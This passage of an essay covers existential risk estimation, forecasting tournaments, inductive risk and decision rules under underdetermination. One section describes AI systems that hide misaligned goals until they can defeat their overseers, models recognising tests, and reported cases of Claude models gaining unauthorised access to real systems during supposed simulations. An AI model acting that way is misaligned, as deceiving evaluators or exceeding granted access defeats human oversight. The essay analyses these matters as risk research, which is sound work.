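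Each probability must also assume that the earlier steps have happened. If six steps each have a probability of 0.5 when considered alone, but the first makes all the others certain, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, not 1.6 per cent. The estimate also depends on how the question is framed. Someone who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a probability of 0.8, will estimate a 74 per cent chance of extinction.

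Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at about 1.6 per cent, but argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty about each step is very large. For example, if each of six steps has an equal chance of being 0.1 or 0.9, the average of the possible products is also about 1.6 per cent. The median is only 0.07 per cent, and more than half of the average comes from the one case in 64 where every step is 0.9. The average is still the right credence for someone who has to act now, but it does not show that most of the danger lies in one unlikely combination, which further research might rule out.

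Engineers have better tools for such problems. A fault tree allows for several routes to the same failure, and a Bayesian network also shows how one step changes the probability of another. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks highly, but in 2020 they knew of nobody who had applied one directly to existential risk.

### Asking experts

Many published figures are one person's opinion, sometimes formed for a different purpose. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction to decide how much weight to give future generations. This comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. Stern did not derive the figure from a study of the dangers, though it sounds like a finding about extinction. Rowe and Beard warn that numbers produced for purposes like this are easy to misapply.

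Surveys combine many opinions, but experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may share the same mistakes. Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 10, 50 and 90 per cent respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction, but the experts' own estimates of the combined risk are 9, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

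Beard and colleagues think researchers should make more use of structured methods in which experts have to explain their answers. In the Delphi technique, a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons before each new round. David Manheim took a different approach, interviewing infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Several said it could never happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them describe the properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health services would always stop it in time.

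Manheim's questions led the expert to replace a bare refusal with a claim about public health that other people could examine. This made the expert's grounds more demonstrable, but it did not make anyone's estimate correct.

### The forecasting tournament

The most ambitious attempt to combine these methods was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says it brought together specialists in the relevant dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants worked through four stages, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

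The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report medians of 3 per cent for AI experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less.

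Months of argument hardly changed these estimates. The tournament's report, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and even though participants were offered money for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. People who still differ eightfold after seeing the same evidence and hearing each other's reasons are probably relying on different starting credences.

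### Scoring the forecasters

The participants also answered questions about the near future, partly so the organisers could see whether the more accurate forecasters expected more or less danger. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores.

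Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters on both questions, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on hydrogen.

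Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk. Thirty-eight questions are a small sample, and more will resolve in 2030, so a correlation may still appear. Even then, it would validate the extinction forecasts only if skill at predicting things like the price of hydrogen carries over to predicting human extinction. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out whether it does.

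Waiting cannot settle the matter either. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival to 2100 would barely favour the lower estimate. People who said 1 per cent gave survival a probability of 0.99, and people who said 6 per cent gave it 0.94, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05.

The organisers tried to get around this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It worked as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that reciprocal scoring depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they try harder, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to study. Participants in a future tournament might stay close to the published medians.

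Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot be used to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the difference between the forecasters' average scores is tiny compared with the effect of luck. With a common scoring rule based on logarithms, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts.

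That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get easier questions than the other. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. The error would show up sooner if all the questions were about rare events. Someone who puts 1 per cent on each of 300 independent events has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none of them happen, so that outcome would suggest that the estimates were too high. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, but this would require hundreds of rare events similar enough to human extinction for the result to apply to it, and nobody has such a set.

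### Should policy depend on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction, though they do not object to such forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a probability alone is not enough. It needs support, such as the frequency of similar events or a reliable theory. Estimates of asteroid risk have both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physicists can calculate the effects of a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for AI, so they regard the estimates as guesses expressed as numbers. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would bias the average estimate upwards.

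The usual reply is that declining to estimate a risk also implies a judgement about it. Suppose a government could halve the risk of extinction for $8 billion, and it values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above two in a million. If the government refuses to pay, it is acting as though the risk is lower than that or the measure would not work, even if it has not estimated the risk.

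This reply shows that governments cannot avoid the question, but it does not make the available answers any better. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that, with billions of lives at stake, the same arithmetic could be used to justify almost anything with an invented 1 per cent. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers answered that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also help if it is high. This is a good objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor make a confident forecast of their own, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

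How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard point out that comparing costs with benefits requires a fairly accurate probability, while deciding which of two dangers to tackle first requires only a ranking. Groups that want to work together may need only an upper or lower limit they can all accept. Rowe and Beard also warn that an overconfident estimate can lead to worse decisions than having no estimate.

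An estimate with a wide range can still be useful. One study estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 per cent. Over ten years, the chance is between one in 10,000 and about one in two. Rowe and Beard argue that such a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention to the risk, although policymakers may conclude from the wide range that nobody knows anything and ignore it.

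Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field's methods contain hidden assumptions about values. Under a widely used definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. What counts as potential depends on contested beliefs, such as whether people ought to settle other planets or create as many happy lives as possible. Two people with identical expectations about the future could therefore report different levels of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp also criticise studying hazards one at a time, because this neglects how vulnerable societies are and how one crisis can worsen another. Their argument does not show that published estimates are too high or too low. Asking only about extinction avoids much of the problem with values, but does not address how hazards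 interact.

### AI and the test that comes only once

Estimates differ most on the risk from AI. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38 per cent, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one above 10 per cent from a leading researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that experience cannot settle this dispute in time. An AI system weaker than its overseers has a reason to behave well even if its goals conflict with theirs, because they could shut it down. A dangerous system is then about as likely to behave well as a safe one, so good behaviour is poor evidence of safety. The difference would appear only when a system became powerful enough to defeat its overseers, and they would have no second attempt.

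Empiricists reply that a system is unlikely to hide bad goals perfectly until that moment, and that weaker systems will make mistakes that people survive and can study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

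The main question is whether weak systems fail for the same reasons strong ones would. If they do, engineers can learn from small failures, as they do with aircraft. But if a strong system would behave differently because it could succeed, fixing the small failures may remove the warning signs without removing the danger. Kelvin made a similar mistake when he assumed that rock that stays rigid for hours would stay rigid for millions of years. The possibility of such a change does not show how probable it is, however, and evidence from increasingly capable systems can narrow the gap between weak systems and strong ones.

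Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from the company's current models is low. It claims that the models probably cannot do much harm in secret, the faults Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, severe hidden faults are very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop most of the rest. Anthropic says this could be wrong if the models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, if their abilities change suddenly as they grow, or if they recognise tests more often than it thinks.

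METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

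These two judgements are compatible because a weak argument can have a conclusion that is probably true. Suppose Anthropic's methods would indicate a low risk with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.7 if it is high. A finding of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1.36, which would raise a credence of 80 per cent to 84. Jurkovic and colleagues also based their conclusion on the models' limited abilities, but that reason will weaken as the models improve. Their verdict covers only the models Anthropic had by July 2026, so it neither supports nor contradicts an estimate of more than 10 per cent for AI in general.

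The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would expect.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders need to see the evidence as well as the evaluators' verdict. She calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. Published evidence would let other scientists reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did their work well.

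Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of that evidence secret. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data for this work. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outside scientists cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

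## Choosing what to do when theories cannot be told apart

Doctors, companies and governments often have to act before anyone can tell which theory is true. The physicists at Los Alamos had to decide in July 1945 whether to test the bomb, and governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing human extinction while forecasters disagree about its probability. Choosing to wait also has consequences. If a doctor delays aggressive treatment until the diagnosis is certain, a patient who turns out to be healthy avoids the side effects, but a sick patient goes untreated in the meantime.

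### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists should require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should want to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before accepting that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

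The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A false positive makes the chemicals look more dangerous than they are, which leads to needlessly strict regulation and costs industry money. A false negative leads to lax regulation and harms public health. In a given study, a stricter standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Only a larger or better study can reduce both, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

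### Jeffrey's reply and the answer to it

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet to inject pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inject children. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, its verdict will be wrong for one of them. If it applies the strictest standard to everyone, the vet will throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should report a probability and let each user weigh the consequences.

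Jeffrey admitted that this proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. His position is consistent, but someone still has to decide which probability to report.

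Douglas gives a more practical answer, that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had been fed dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 and 1990, and each examination produced different tumour counts. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree on some of the slides and settled the matter by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless rather than cancerous will make dioxin look safer. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the livers of rats on the two highest doses showed other signs of poisoning that could reveal the dose. A regulator who received only a final probability would not know about any of these choices.

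Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, adds that even choosing which probability to recommend is a decision, and that experts often cannot separate their beliefs from their values. Suppose someone asks an expert on lorries whether there is time to cross the road before a lorry arrives. An expert who says "yes" has weighed both the lorry's speed and how bad it would be for the person to be hit. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

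Other philosophers think this gives scientists too much responsibility. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) warns that decisions may be skewed if scientists and policymakers both allow for the social consequences. For example, if a toxicologist sets a safe dose ten times too low as a precaution, and a regulator who does not know this divides it by ten again, the legal limit will be 100 times stricter than the evidence suggests. *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (Uygun Tunc and Tunc, 2025) argues that a standard of evidence set using social values can be called arbitrary, just as one set without them can.

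Douglas's example shows that Jeffrey's division of labour cannot be complete, but not that scientists should make the final choice. The pathologists could have reported two counts, one treating every borderline growth as harmless and the other treating every one as cancerous. The regulator could then have seen the range of results and decided which error was worse.

### Manski's method

In econometrics, a quantity is "partially identified" when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades developing ways to use such ranges, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) proposes using them to handle underdetermination. Suppose researchers follow up 80 per cent of the patients in a study and find that 60 per cent of those have recovered. The overall recovery rate is 48 per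 cent (0.8 × 0.6) if none of the missing patients recovered and 68 per cent if all of them did. Studying more patients will not narrow this range if a fifth of them still go missing.

Researchers often assume that the missing patients resemble the rest, which gives exactly 60 per cent. Manski objects that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions give more precise but less trustworthy conclusions. He also rejects the common practice of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. He knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more often true, and nobody has shown that choosing them leads to better decisions. A decision-maker can instead keep every credible theory and compare how each action would turn out under all of them.

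This method still depends on a judgement about which theories are credible. For any set of data, some of the theories that fit it predict disaster whatever anyone does, and Manski needs a reason to exclude them. He concedes that credibility may "defy deep definition". Simplicity or fit with established knowledge may therefore still influence the choice of theories, although a decision-maker who keeps several theories relies on them less than one who keeps only the simplest.

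### One decision under three rules

Suppose theories A and B both fit all the evidence. Going ahead with a project gains 10 units of welfare if A is true and loses 100 if B is true. Holding back gives 0 in either case.

The oldest rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability of B, proceeding has an expected value of

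10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

This is above zero only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Rudner's point follows, because if the possible loss were 1,000, proceeding would be worthwhile only if *p* were below about 1 per cent.

Manski discusses two other rules for people who think they have no credible basis for choosing *p*. The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an action's result is than the best result any available action could have achieved if the same theory is true.

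| | Result if A is true | Result if B is true | Worst result | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both rules favour holding back here, but they can give different results. If the project gained 1,000 under A, the largest regret would be 1,000 for holding back and 100 for proceeding. Minimax regret would then favour proceeding, while maximin would still favour holding back.

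Each rule has a weakness. Expected value needs a probability, and the evidence may not provide one. Maximin ignores how much a cautious person gives up. Jeffrey called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because people who follow it act as though nature were choosing the facts to hurt them. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

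Minimax regret has a less obvious fault, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the planner could also expand the project, gaining 200 if A is true and losing 250 if B is true. The largest regret is now 190 for proceeding, 200 for holding back and 250 for expanding. Under this rule the planner should now proceed, although the results of proceeding and holding back have not changed.

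### Doing part of it

A planner who can divide an action has another option. Suppose the planner carries out a fraction *x* of the project, and that gains and losses shrink in proportion. The regret is 10(1 − *x*) if A is true and 100*x* if B is true. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

10(1 − *x*) = 100*x*, so *x* = 1/11

Doing 9.1 per cent of the project therefore reduces the largest regret from 10 to 9.1. The improvement is small because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If both were 100, doing half of the project would reduce the largest regret from 100 to 50.

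Manski recommends this approach for choosing between medical treatments when nobody knows which is better. Giving each treatment to some of the patients avoids giving everyone the worse one. The other rules don't lead to such a compromise, because under maximin it is still best to do none of the project, and under expected value it is best to do all or none of it unless *p* is exactly 1/11, when every fraction is equally good.

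Some actions cannot be divided. In Jeffrey's example, a skater unsure of the ice on a lake "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". The planner could draw lots and proceed with a probability of 1/11, which makes the expected regret 9.1 whichever theory is true. But if the planner draws the lot to proceed and B is true, the loss is still the full 100.

Scaling down an action may not make its worst outcome any less severe. A laboratory could run a collider for a tenth of the planned time, but a single dangerous collision would still destroy the whole Earth. The shorter run would reduce the chance of a disaster, but only slightly if theory B implied that the first few collisions were deadly.

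### Theories that nobody has listed

All these calculations assume that either A or B is true, and Manski acknowledges that ordinary decision theory does not deal with unconceived alternatives. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to include them. They give each theory a degree of membership, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. They also add a residual state to the list, which represents whatever nobody has thought of. Since nobody can say what would happen in that state, the decision-maker sets limits on how good or bad each action could be.

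In one version of the method, the planner multiplies each regret by the theory's degree of membership. Suppose A has a membership of 1 and B has 0.05. The largest weighted regret is 10 for holding back and 5 for proceeding, so the planner should proceed. Now suppose there is also a residual state with a membership of 0.02, in which holding back still gives 0 but proceeding could lose up to 1,000. The largest weighted regret for proceeding rises to 20, so the planner should hold back. If the greatest possible loss were 400, that regret would be 8, and the planner should still proceed.

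The decision therefore depends on how large the loss could be if a theory that nobody has described is true. Dominitz and Manski's method at least requires the planner to state an upper limit on that loss, so that others can dispute it. But the planner often has little basis for choosing a limit when the feared loss is the end of humanity.

### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people may need to guard against a serious danger before they have conclusive evidence of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI, cites a European Commission statement from 2000 that the proportionality of protective measures "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". A European court has also ruled that authorities should put health, safety and the environment before economic interests.

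In its strongest form, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause grave harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The argument for this is that a catastrophe may be irreversible, and that the burden of proof should fall on the people who would profit from the activity rather than on its potential victims. But no safety argument is beyond all doubt, so a strict reading would forbid the Trinity test, both colliders, and even dropping a pencil.

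A deeper objection is that precaution has risks too. Withholding a vaccine until nobody can doubt its safety protects people from a bad batch but exposes them to the disease. If the principle forbids any action that might cause grave harm, it forbids both giving the vaccine and withholding it. In the example of theories A and B, suppose that holding back loses 90 if A is true because the project would have prevented a disaster. The largest regret is now 100 for either choice, and proceeding has the higher expected value whenever B's probability is below 50 per cent. The threshold was 9.1 per cent before this loss was included.

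The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that this principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens human existence. The principle avoids the pencil problem, and it works well when only one choice could be catastrophic and the other would do limited harm. It provides no clear guidance when both choices could be catastrophic. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Someone who agrees with them and accepts Sunstein's principle has a reason to oppose the restrictions.

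### When a partial test is worth its cost

When no experiment can settle which theory is true, a partial test may still help with the decision. It is worth running only if at least one possible result would change what the decision-maker does. Jeffrey describes a simple case with two hypotheses and a test with two possible results. There are four rules for choosing a hypothesis after the test, and two of them each choose a fixed hypothesis regardless of the result. If one of those two is the best rule, the test is useless for the decision.

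Return to the original project, and suppose that B has a probability of 20 per cent. Without a test, the planner should hold back and get 0. Now suppose that a test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, whichever theory is true. If it favours A, the probability of B falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3 per cent

This is below 9.1 per cent, so the planner should proceed. If the test favours B, the planner should still hold back. The expected value of following the test is 0.76 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.6 units, so the test is worth up to that much.

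A test that is right only 60 per cent of the time is no use to this planner. A result in favour of A lowers the probability of B from 20 to about 14 per cent, which is still too high to proceed, so the planner will hold back whatever the result. A scientist might still want the result as evidence. If the probability of B had started at 12 per cent, the same result would have lowered it to about 8 per cent, which is low enough to proceed, and the test would have been useful.

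The value of a test also depends on the decision rule. Manski measures inductive risk by multiplying the probability of an error by the loss it would cause. For someone who follows the 95 per cent test, this risk is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if A is true and 0.05 × 100 = 5 if B is true. The largest regret is therefore 5, compared with 10 for always holding back, so a planner who uses minimax regret should also want the test. A planner who uses maximin should not want it, because the test might miss B, so the worst outcome of proceeding would still be a loss of 100.

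Small studies, like short historical records, easily miss rare harms. The Dow study had about 50 female rats at each dose. If a low dose caused cancer in one extra rat in 100, there would be a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of no extra cases in a group of 50. A larger study could provide more evidence, but a regulator should pay for it only if some possible result would change the legal limit.

### Good enough to act on

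A theory can be good enough to act on without being true. Ord and colleagues call a theory or model "adequate" if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. A climate model that gets only the global temperature right may be adequate for some questions, but not for working out how local changes in rainfall will affect future generations.

Underdetermination therefore matters for a decision only when the competing theories disagree about the consequences of the available actions. A sailor in 1600 who needed the position of Mars could use either Copernicus's system or Tycho's, because both gave the same answer. But whether microscopic black holes evaporate mattered to the builders of the LHC, because running the collider might have been dangerous if they did not.

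A theory can also justify an action even though it is probably false. In the original example, a 10 per cent chance that B is true is enough reason for the planner to hold back. To show that the planner chose badly, a critic would have to show that the probability is below 9.1 per cent, not just that B is unlikely, or dispute the gains and losses.

A good outcome also does not show that the theory behind a decision was true. A project can succeed because A is true, because B is true but an unrelated fault prevented the harm, or because some third theory is true. The LHC could have run safely even if every published argument for its safety had contained a mistake.
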